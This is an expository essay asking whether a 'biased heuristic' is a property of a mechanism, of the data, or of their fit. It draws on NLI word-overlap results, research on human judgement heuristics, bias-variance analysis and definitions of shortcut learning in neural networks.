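# Whether "biased heuristic" describes a mechanism or the distribution it is used on

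## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's answers match a collection of examples. Many networks learn heuristics this way, which are rules that produce answers from a few cues and ignore other relevant information. Researchers tend to call such a rule a "biased heuristic" when its errors all run in one direction. The same rule can be almost always right on one collection of examples and always wrong on another, so it is unclear whether "biased" describes the rule, the examples or the way the two fit together. The phrase suggests the first, as if the rule were a faulty part that someone could find inside the network and remove.

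A standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether sentence A entails sentence B, meaning that B must be true if A is. One simple rule is to answer "yes" whenever every word of B occurs in A. This rule gives the correct answer for "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and "Tourists helped the lawyer", but it also gives "yes" for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where A does not entail B. Suppose there are three collections of sentence pairs, and every pair has complete word overlap. A entails B in 90% of the pairs in the first collection, 50% in the second, and none in the third, which someone built to defeat the rule. Because the rule gives "yes" for every pair, its accuracy is 90%, 50% and 0% respectively.

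These invented numbers are close to real ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the overlap pairs in the training set of MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs, and found 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time. Even the 261 exceptions do little to make a network drop the rule, because in 133 of them A contains a negation and B does not ("I don't care", "I care"), and a network can handle those with a second rule about negation. The paper also introduced HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every pair has full word overlap, and in exactly half of them A does not entail B, so the rule scores 50% on HANS as a whole and 0% on the half that contradicts it.

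### Networks, circuits and ablation

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates those lists layer by layer. Attention heads and MLP layers do most of the updating. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give every other token, then adds in a weighted mix of information from those tokens. An MLP layer updates each token's list separately. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour.

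The word-overlap rule could be a circuit of this sort. Some heads would match each word of B with the same word in A (trained networks do contain such heads), and later components would raise the score for "entails" when every word of B has a match. This describes a mechanism by stating what triggers it and what effect it has. The description applies equally to all three collections because it doesn't specify whether the answer is right.

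Researchers test whether a component contributes to a behaviour by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and observing what changes. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) uses mean ablation, a common variant that replaces a head's output with its average over the training data. The later layers still receive a value of a familiar size, but it carries no information about the particular sentence.

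Suppose somebody ablates the matching heads, and the network guesses at random because it can no longer detect overlap. Accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on the first collection, stays at 50% on the second, and rises from 0% to 50% on the third. A researcher who tested only the first collection would report that the ablation damaged a useful component, while one who tested only the third would report that the same ablation repaired the network.

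### What an error rate depends on

Machine learning has a standard way of writing down how often a network goes wrong:

R(f; D) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ], with pairs (x, y) drawn from D

Here f is the network or rule, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, or the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from D. With this loss, R is the share of wrong answers.

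The symbol D packs two things together, and it helps to pull them apart. The probability of drawing a particular pair is P(x), how often that input turns up, times P(y | x), how likely each answer is to be the correct one for that input. The error then becomes a sum over inputs:

R = Σ P(x) · Σ P(y | x) · loss(f(x), y)

where the first sum runs over inputs and the second over possible answers. So the error rate has three inputs: the mechanism f, the frequency of inputs P(x), and the task P(y | x), which fixes what counts as correct. (The loss is strictly a fourth, since somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake costs. It is part of the standard people set, so it can travel with the task.) Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a university textbook, define the task in just this way, as the true distribution of answers given the input, and add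 that tasks are "always defined by humans" and do not sit in the data.

Only P(x) differs between the three invented collections. Let s be the share of pairs in which A does not entail B. The rule is wrong on all of those pairs and right on the rest, so R = s, which is 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the three collections respectively. The task is the same in every collection, since "the doctors visited the lawyer" never implies "the lawyer visited the doctors". The textbook gives a more everyday example, in which a system that recognises the people in an office then has to recognise one of them in a party costume. The costume changes the input but not the correct name.

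A change of task alters the correct answers without changing the inputs. Suppose someone looking for copied text uses the third collection to find out whether B reuses A's vocabulary. The rule that scored 0% now scores 100% on the same sentences. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a dataset in which shape and colour always go together. If all its circles are red and all its squares are blue, a classifier that uses shape and one that uses colour both get every example right. If the users want to sort by shape this year and by colour next year, the data stays the same, but the correct answer for a red square changes.

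Real datasets contain decisions of this kind too. Strictly, "The actor was helped by the judge" does not contradict "The actor helped the judge", since each may have helped the other, and the right label would be "neutral". But most readers take the first sentence to suggest that the second is false, and "contradiction" would also fit MNLI's looser instructions. McCoy and colleagues avoided the problem in HANS by merging the two labels into "non-entailment". Before that merger, whoever wrote the annotation guidelines decided whether a network that answered "neutral" had made an error.

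A change in the mix of inputs is easy to confuse with a change in the task when the inputs are described coarsely. If an analyst records only whether a pair of sentences has full word overlap, the chance that a full-overlap pair is a true entailment drops from 90% to 50% to zero as the mix changes, and the task seems to have changed. An analyst who records the whole sentences can see that only the mix has changed. A network whose circuits carry forward only the overlap is limited to the coarse description, because by the time it produces an answer it has lost the word order that separates true entailments from the other pairs.

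### A key and its lock

Philosophers distinguish a thing's intrinsic properties, which it has whatever surrounds it, from its relational ones. A key's shape is intrinsic, but being the right key is relational, because a locksmith can make it the wrong key by changing the lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with the example of mass, which is intrinsic, and weight, which is not. It also warns that "relational" is not strictly the opposite of "intrinsic", since having longer legs than arms is a relation among a person's own parts. For networks, the important question is whether a property depends on something outside the network.

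The philosopher David Lewis proposed that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings can differ in their other properties. This test can be run on a network because its weights can be copied exactly. If two copies of a network use the overlap rule, the one applied to the first collection has an error rate of 10% and the one applied to the third has an error rate of 100%. Being wrong most of the time is therefore not an intrinsic property of the network. Moving it from the first collection to the third makes it unreliable in roughly the sense in which Socrates's death made Xanthippe a widow, which changed a fact about her without itself altering her.

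Some dispositions (tendencies such as fragility) seem to depend on an object's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions discusses the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's key, which is disposed to open his front door but seems to lose that disposition when somebody replaces the lock. One reply is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which is intrinsic and which it keeps when the lock is replaced. Jennifer McKitrick rejects this reply and lists other dispositions that appear to depend on surroundings, including vulnerability and visibility. The philosopher Seungbae Park disputes both her definition and her examples.

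Anyone who wants to locate bias inside a network can make the same move. Whether a network "tends to be wrong on the text its users send" depends on the users, but if it "tends to answer 'yes' to pairs with swapped subject and object, where the entailment task requires 'no'", the same is true of every copy, wherever it runs. This second description, however, specifies the inputs and the task. Much of the dispute is about whether it finds the bias in the mechanism or only puts the rest of the error formula into the name.

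### Three candidate answers

One answer is that "biased" describes a property of the mechanism. The best evidence for this would be a feature that all biased mechanisms have and all others lack, and that can be described without mentioning data or correct answers. A rule that did badly on every possible mix of inputs would also support this answer, since its poor performance would not depend on the distribution. The three collections look like evidence against this answer, but its defenders can reply that the overlap rule was biased all along and that the bias was just not visible on the first collection. They must then explain why the rule's results on the third collection are a better guide to whether it is biased than its results on the first.

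Another answer is that the bias is in the distribution and the task that labels it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), for example, write in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* of "biases in training distributions" that let a model do well with shallow heuristics. If the bias were only there, we could predict the errors from the data alone, and any network that fitted the same examples equally well would make the same mistakes.

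The remaining possibility is that "biased" describes the relation between a mechanism and the distribution and task it is used on, as "right key" describes the relation between a key and a lock. This answer requires evidence that whether a heuristic counts as biased can change when only the data changes, and also when only the mechanism changes. The three collections provide evidence of the first.

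The same paper by McCoy, Min and Linzen comes close to a direct test of the second condition. They took BERT, a language network already trained on general text, and trained it further on MNLI one hundred separate times, varying only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On MNLI pairs held out of training, all hundred networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

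Every network faced the same swapped pairs under the same task, so P(x) and P(y | x) were identical for all of them. The only term left in the formula that could produce the spread is f. Two networks with equal training accuracy can thus have different errors elsewhere, and no description of the data alone will say which network has which. (McCoy and colleagues equalised nothing by hand, and the matching scores are for held-out examples rather than for the training examples themselves. If anything this helps the argument, because the networks were alike even on new cases of the familiar kind.)

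All hundred networks scored at least 93% on the other half of HANS, the overlap pairs where "yes" is correct. This is evidence that the better networks did not do better on the swapped pairs, where "no" is always correct, simply by answering "no" more readily. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) also reports evidence from inside the networks that those that did relatively well on the overlap cases used features of sentence structure, while the others relied on something close to an unordered bag of words.

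The distribution answer still holds in some cases. On passive pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", none of the hundred networks scored above 4%, so the choice of network made almost no difference. It is hard to say how much of this uniform failure comes from MNLI, because all hundred networks also started from the same BERT weights. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the results would have varied more if BERT's pretraining had been repeated from scratch for each network.

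## What "bias" and "heuristic" mean in research on human judgement

Psychologists had much the same argument about people long before anyone had it about networks. One camp showed that people judge by simple rules that lead to predictable errors. The other replied that the same rules give good answers in the settings where people normally use them, and that many of the errors came from the questions experimenters chose. The two camps also used "bias" in different senses.

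### From a search method to a source of error

"Heuristic" comes from a Greek word for finding things out. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, trace its modern use to the mathematician George Polya, who used it for methods that help find a proof, as opposed to the analysis that checks one. In the 1950s Herbert Simon applied the idea to ordinary decisions. Chess has a best sequence of moves, but no person or computer can search every possible game to find it, so a player needs a way to search fewer. Simon's own example was "satisficing", which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it.

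In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to use heuristics to explain why people make mistakes. Their 1974 paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describes three. People who use representativeness judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. People who use availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who use anchoring start from an initial number and adjust it too little. In one of the paper's examples, people are told that a neighbour describes Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail, and they estimate how likely he is to be a librarian, a farmer or a member of some other profession. They rank the jobs by how well Steve fits the stereotype of each and ignore the base rate, which is how many people do each job, even though there are many more farmers than librarians.

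How much accuracy is lost by ignoring the base rate depends on the population. Suppose the description fits 40% of librarians and 10% of farmers. In a town with equal numbers of each, "librarian" is the right answer for 80% of those who fit the description. In a town with twenty farmers for every librarian, it is right for about 17% of them. Although the same method does well in one town and badly in the other, Tversky and Kahneman put the fault in the method, because any reasonable estimate should take the base rate into account, and someone who did so would answer well in both towns. Their argument assumes that a rule that uses more information does at least as well as one that uses less. Other researchers later tested this assumption.

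Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general, and introduced them through a rule that mostly works. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it, and within any one scene the more distant objects do look less sharp. But people often overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. Someone who averaged these errors over a year of mixed weather might find no bias.

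The choice of questions matters in a similar way. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often in the first or the third position of English words. Two-thirds of participants favoured the first position for most of the five letters, although all five are more common in the third. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to availability, since it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that most consonants are more common in the first position. Someone who always answered "first" would therefore be right about most consonants but wrong about all five in the test. Similarly, the word-overlap rule is right on most of MNLI's overlap pairs but wrong on half of HANS.

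An unusual sample like this can still help an experimenter find out which rule people follow, because that requires questions on which the rule gives a wrong answer. The 1974 paper's subtitle reflects this approach: "Biases in judgments reveal some heuristics of thinking under uncertainty". But the sample can't be used to estimate how often people go wrong in general. In this case the availability explanation is also doubtful. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) measured availability by how many words people could produce for a letter in a fixed time and by how quickly they produced the first one. Neither measure predicted people's frequency judgements over a larger set of letters. The judgements roughly followed the true frequencies, though people overestimated the low ones and underestimated the high ones.

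### Ecological rationality

Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, write that a heuristic is "neither good nor bad per se". They call a decision ecologically rational if it comes from using a heuristic in a setting where that heuristic typically leads to good outcomes. The idea goes back to Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the person, both of which are needed to explain the behaviour. The idea also draws on Egon Brunswik, who thought psychologists should study natural environments and the cues people use to infer what they cannot observe directly.

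One of Todd and Gigerenzer's examples is the rule "trust your doctor". It works well if doctors are competent and have no reason to recommend anything but the best treatment, but badly if they fear lawsuits, earn a fee for each procedure, or misunderstand health statistics. In a survey of 824 American surgeons, obstetricians and other specialists at high risk of litigation, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, which means choosing tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves legally. Patients who follow the same rule can therefore end up with very different health. A health system could improve outcomes by changing either the patients' rule or the doctors' incentives.

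In an earlier paper, *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007), Todd and Gigerenzer accept that people can apply heuristics in the wrong environments and make errors as a result, as Tversky and Kahneman's tradition had emphasised. So both camps agree that heuristics often work and sometimes fail. They disagree about which environment should count when someone calls a rule biased, and about whether the standard should be accuracy or consistency with logic and probability theory. (Some of Tversky and Kahneman's results are pairs of judgements that contradict each other, and no choice of environment can make both of them right.)

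Ecological rationality has its own weakness, because researchers can always call a rule well adapted after finding an environment where it works. The claim is informative only if they can say in advance which environments suit which rules. Todd and Gigerenzer admit in the 2007 paper that they lack a deep account of why particular environments suit particular rules, and that nobody knows exactly how people recognise which kind of environment they are in.

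The philosopher Kim Sterelny also objected that simple rules might be enough for catching a ball but not for catching a liar. A liar who knows the rule can arrange the cues to defeat it, so the mix of inputs changes in response to the rule. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021) discuss this objection in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* and answer that opponents are also hard to predict, and that simple rules tend to do best relative to complex ones when uncertainty is high.

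### Take-the-best and the weighted sum

Take-the-best is the heuristic for which researchers have worked out the suitable environments in most detail. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed it in 1996 as a model of how people decide which of two options scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses yes-or-no cues and has three steps:

1. Look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
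2. Stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the option that has it.

The validity of a cue is C/(C + W), where C is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right option and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Validity depends on the environment, so the same three steps can produce different search orders in different environments.

Suppose the cues for city size, in order, are being the capital, having a top-division football team, and having a university. Neither city A nor city B is the capital, so the search continues. A has a team and B does not, so the search stops and the answer is that A is larger. It makes no difference that B has a university and A does not.

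A more thorough method is to give each cue a weight, add up the weights of the cues that each option has, and choose the option with the higher total. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives a condition under which this always leads to the same choice as take-the-best. If the weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ are in the order in which take-the-best searches the cues, the condition is:

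wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙ, for every i from 1 to n − 1

Each weight has to be larger than the sum of all the later ones, so that the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one. The weights 4, 2 and 1 satisfy this, since 4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1. If the first cue favours A and the other two favour B, A wins by 4 to 3, and take-the-best also chooses A. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the first weight is smaller than the sum of the other two, so B wins by 4 to 3, but take-the-best still chooses A. The inequality has to be strict because weights of 2, 1 and 1 would produce a tie here, which would have to be broken by guessing.

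Even when the condition fails, the two methods may rarely disagree. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, they choose different options only if the first cue opposes both of the others. If few pairs of cities have this pattern, take-the-best loses very little, but the methods would disagree every time on a test set made up entirely of such pairs.

Two further conditions concern the pair of options instead of the weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Both methods then choose it. Cumulative dominance is a looser version that compares running totals. If A has the first and third cues and B has only the second, the running totals are 1, 1, 2 for A and 0, 1, 1 for B. A is never behind, so both methods choose A as long as the weights never increase from one cue to the next.

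Gigerenzer reports that Özgür Şimşek (2013) checked how often at least one of the three conditions held in 51 real datasets from fields such as biology, business and medicine. In the median dataset, at least one held for 90% of the pairs, and for 97% after Şimşek converted the numerical cues to yes-or-no ones. This is good evidence that take-the-best often gives the same answer as a weighted sum, but that answer can still be wrong.

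### Contests between simple rules and regression

The conditions explain how a simple rule can equal a complex one, but in some tests the simple rule did better. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study in which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared multiple regression, tallying and take-the-best on 20 datasets. Every question was a paired comparison, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression estimated the best weight for each cue from the data, while tallying gave every cue the same weight and counted how many favoured each option. The researchers used cross-validation, fitting each method to one part of the data and testing it on the rest.

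Regression fitted the training data best, but on average tallying and take-the-best both predicted the new data better. Take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences at talks to guess how well take-the-best had done, experienced decision theorists consistently expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

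Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) then compared take-the-best with stronger rivals, including a small neural network, at judging which city is larger. Take-the-best equalled or beat them when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, and did worse with larger samples. Henry Brighton later pointed out that their test data included the training examples, which favours a method that memorises. When he tested only on new examples, take-the-best did better than every rival at all sample sizes.

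A simple rule can lose its advantage when there is more training data. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed one of the original 20 datasets, which has ten price cues for 22 houses, making 231 possible pairs. Take-the-best predicted the remaining pairs better than regression after training on 20 pairs, but regression did better after training on 100. The houses, cues and task were the same both times, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the amount of training data.

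### Statistical bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain these reversals by dividing up the error. Suppose a method learns from a sample and then predicts a number. Let f be the true value, g the prediction the method learns from one particular sample, and m the average of g over all possible samples of that size. The statistical bias is m − f, or how far the method is from the truth on average. The variance is the average of (g − m)², which measures how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. The expected squared error in predicting a new observation is then:

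error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise

This is because g − f equals (g − m) + (m − f). When this sum is squared and averaged over samples, the squared terms give the variance and the squared statistical bias. The remaining term is 2(m − f) times the average of (g − m), which is zero because m is the average of g. The noise is random variation in the new observation, which no method can predict.

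A statistically biased method can therefore be more accurate if it has a low enough variance. Suppose the true value is 1 and individual observations have a variance of 4. One method predicts the average of the sample, and another predicts half of that average. The first has no statistical bias, while the second is too low by 0.5 on average, but halving a number divides its variance by four. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the errors are:

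| Prediction | 2 observations | 16 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Half the sample average | 0.75 | 0.31 |

The halving method is better than the sample average for samples of fewer than 12 and worse for larger ones. Which method is better also depends on the true value. If it were 3 instead of 1, the halving method's error with two observations would be 2.75, which is worse than the sample average's 2.

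Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with curves. They invented a town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, and fitted curves of different complexity to samples of 30 noisy observations. A quadratic curve cannot match a cubic one, so it has some statistical bias. A degree-10 curve is flexible enough to have no bias, but it also fits the noise, and it made worse predictions than the quadratic.

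They then compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that accounts for how the cues depend on one another when ordering them. Take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version in one artificial environment and worse in another, although it had no statistical bias in either. The difference came almost entirely from variance. In the second environment, each cue outweighed all the later ones combined, so a rule can satisfy the matching condition and still predict worse than another rule.

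"Bias" in this sense is very different from a fault in a person's reasoning, but it is no more intrinsic. A method that fits straight lines has no statistical bias if the truth is a straight line, and a lot if the truth is a steep curve. It is also a property of a method over many possible samples. A single trained network makes errors, but without other training runs to average over it has no statistical bias of its own. (The exact sum above holds for squared error. For right-or-wrong answers the parts combine in a more complicated way, though the trade-off remains.)

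### Heuristics as extreme priors

These results seem to suggest that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself. Parpart and colleagues argue that it is not. They use Bayesian inference, which combines the data with a prior, meaning a statement of which values were plausible before the data arrived. A strong prior needs a lot of data to overrule it. In their first model the prior says that the weights of the cues are probably close to zero. Finding the most probable weights w then means minimising:

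‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

X holds the cues, y holds the outcomes, and the first term measures how badly the weights fit the data. The second term penalises large weights, and θ grows as the prior gets stronger. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression.

Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is known, so no weight can have the wrong sign. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their relative sizes become more equal. A choice between two options depends only on these relative sizes. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, every cue counts the same, which is tallying.

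The second model, used to derive take-the-best, has a prior that suppresses only the information in the data about how cues vary together. In the limit, each cue's weight depends only on its validity. Adding a decision rule that follows the single strongest cue produces take-the-best. With the same prior, a rule that counts votes produces tallying instead. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores the relations between cues, but its reliance on one cue comes from the added rule.

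They tested priors of different strengths on the 20 datasets from the earlier contest, training on 10, 20 or 115 pairs where the dataset had enough and repeating each test on 1,000 random splits. In every dataset, an intermediate prior predicted better than both tallying and the regression end of the scale. Regression beat tallying when both were given the direction of each cue in advance. The heuristics regained their advantage over regression when the methods learned the directions from the data, which suggests that regression did worse in the original contest partly because it got some directions wrong.

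In the example with the sample average, an intermediate prior can give a lower error than both methods in the table at both sample sizes. Suppose someone expects the true value to be within about 1 of zero, and uses a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayesian inference then multiplies the sample average by n/(n + 4), where n is the number of observations. This gives an error of 0.67 with two observations and 0.20 with sixteen. But if the true value is 3, the error with two observations is 4.2, about twice that of the plain average.

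The result therefore depends on having a prior that suits the environment. Parpart and colleagues say this too, and they think heuristics do well because they act as strong priors that are roughly right about the world. Their tests show that the best prior strength lies between the extremes, but a person with ten examples would still need a way to find it. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use heuristics or something closer to the intermediate models.

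### The dispute over overconfidence

Overconfidence was one of the main subjects the two camps disagreed about. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are of each answer. They count as overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the percentage they get right. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people answer using a cue, in Brunswik's sense, and that their confidence reflects how often that cue is right in the environment where they learned it. If a cue is right 80% of the time, they will be 80% confident. An experimenter who picks mostly tricky questions, on which the cue is right only 60% of the time, will find 20 points of overconfidence. Questions drawn at random from the original environment should produce no overconfidence.

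Several studies in the 1990s found that representative sampling reduced or even eliminated overconfidence. But Dale Griffin and Tversky had already argued in 1992 that representative questions also tend to be easier. Overconfidence is greater on hard questions, so it might have shrunk because the questions were easier rather than because of the sampling. Other researchers showed that random error can also make people appear overconfident. If people's confidence ratings vary a little by chance, the answers they call 95% certain will include many that they happened to rate too high, so fewer than 95% of the answers in that group will be correct.

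In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) argued that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and ignored important evidence in his criticisms. He had claimed that biases affect judgements about the probability of single events, and they replied that judgements of frequency also show large and systematic biases. If they are right, asking "how many of these?" instead of "how likely is this one?" will not remove the errors in general, though it may in particular cases.

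The choice of questions cannot explain one result in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper. They asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, the group gave a low value that the true answer had a 10% chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The true answers fell beyond each value an average of 24% of the time, so the group was too confident. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that the truth lay beyond them. This group gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, so it was not confident enough. Both groups judged the same quantities, but the direction of the error depended on how the researchers asked.

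Later work separated different kinds of overconfidence. According to *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, yet they tend to think they are worse than others at difficult tasks and better at easy ones. Both errors reverse when the difficulty changes, which fits the view that bias depends on the environment.

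Overprecision, being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, is more persistent. For example, in most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value fell outside those ranges about 30% of the time. Difficulty alone does not excuse this error, because someone who knows little about a quantity can give a wider range.

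## What makes a learned feature a "shortcut"

Machine learning researchers often call a heuristic that proves unreliable a "shortcut", and the word-overlap rule is one of their standard examples. Like "biased", the word suggests a fault in the rule itself. Researchers define it in at least five ways, which do not always pick out the same rules or the same features (a feature is any property a network can compute from its input, such as colour or word overlap). One way to compare the definitions is by what someone would need to know, besides the network's weights, to apply them. If the weights alone were enough to apply one of them, "shortcut" in that sense would describe the mechanism.

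### Failure on a second distribution

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training examples and works on new examples from the same distribution, but fails on examples from a different distribution. The "intended solution" also works on examples from the different distribution.

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars in the training set are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network learned the position rule. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the positions no longer matched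 the shapes. A test set with random sizes would have exposed a network that counted pixels. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations.

To apply this definition, somebody has to choose a second distribution and decide which answers are correct on it. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment much like Mucsányi and colleagues' example of red circles and blue squares. They trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these cues and scored them against labels that followed each cue in turn. Two of the three network designs scored close to 100% with the colour labels and 33.3% with the others, which is chance for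 three classes, so colour was a shortcut under every set of labels except the colour labels.

However, all three network designs consistently favoured colour, and they favoured size when colour was not among the cues. Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complex ones. So we may be able to predict which cue a network will use from its weights and training method, but not whether its users will call that cue a shortcut.

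### The pneumonia classifier

Geirhos and colleagues give a medical example from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

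The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The counts for the full dataset roughly explain this figure. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without it did. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, ranking by hospital orders them correctly 73% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital and a guess is right in half of those cases, so the total is about 0.86.

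To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its split between the hospitals changed. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new X-rays from the first two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because little else differed between the groups.

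In another often-cited result, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. This shows that the X-rays contain the information, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless describe identifying the hospital as something the pneumonia classifier had learned, for instance by detecting a metal token that one hospital placed on its scans.

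Using the hospital as a cue was not obviously a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman criticised people for ignoring the number of farmers when guessing Steve's job, and a hospital's pneumonia rate is the same kind of base rate. Anyone ranking patients from both hospitals in one list should take it into account. Within a single hospital the cue is useless because every patient shares it, and there the same network's AUC was 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Networks trained at only one hospital did about as well on their own hospital's patients, with AUCs of 0.802 and 0.750.

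The network trained on both hospitals also did better in Indiana than the two single-hospital networks, which had AUCs of 0.756 and 0.725. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shortcut made the network worse than the alternatives at a new hospital. The shortcut did make the score of 0.931 a poor predictor of the network's performance in Indiana. Testing at one site does not remove the problem either. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) points out that a hospital may use some scanners for intensive care and others for outpatients, so the scanner can become a cue in the same way.

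### Correlation without causation

Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if its correlation with the correct answer is not causal, since such a correlation may disappear when the process that produces the data changes. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) attributes this definition to Bellamy and colleagues (2022). Applying it requires a causal model, an account of what produces what. For example, pneumonia causes cloudy patches on an X-ray, while a hospital's metal token appears there because of where the patient went. Both features correlate with the diagnosis, and recognizing that the disease causes only the patches requires some knowledge of medicine and hospitals.

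The causal definition and the failure-based definition by Geirhos and colleagues can classify the same feature differently. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm, so a forecaster who relies on the barometer is using a non-causal correlation. The forecaster will still do well unless somebody moves the barometer into a pressurised cabin. The barometer is therefore a shortcut everywhere under the causal definition, but under the failure-based one only if the second distribution includes pressurised cabins.

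### Sensitivity to small changes

A third definition comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider tasks with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. They scale f to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

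E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this is still true after an opponent makes the worst change available:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with the minimum over all δ in Δ(x)

The researcher has to specify Δ(x), the set of changes to x that the opponent may make, and whether a feature is robust can depend on that choice. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If changing each pixel by 2% can always flip the feature but changing each by 1% never can, its worst-case value is −1 when Δ allows 2% changes, which makes it non-robust, and 0.9 when Δ allows only 1% changes, which makes it robust.

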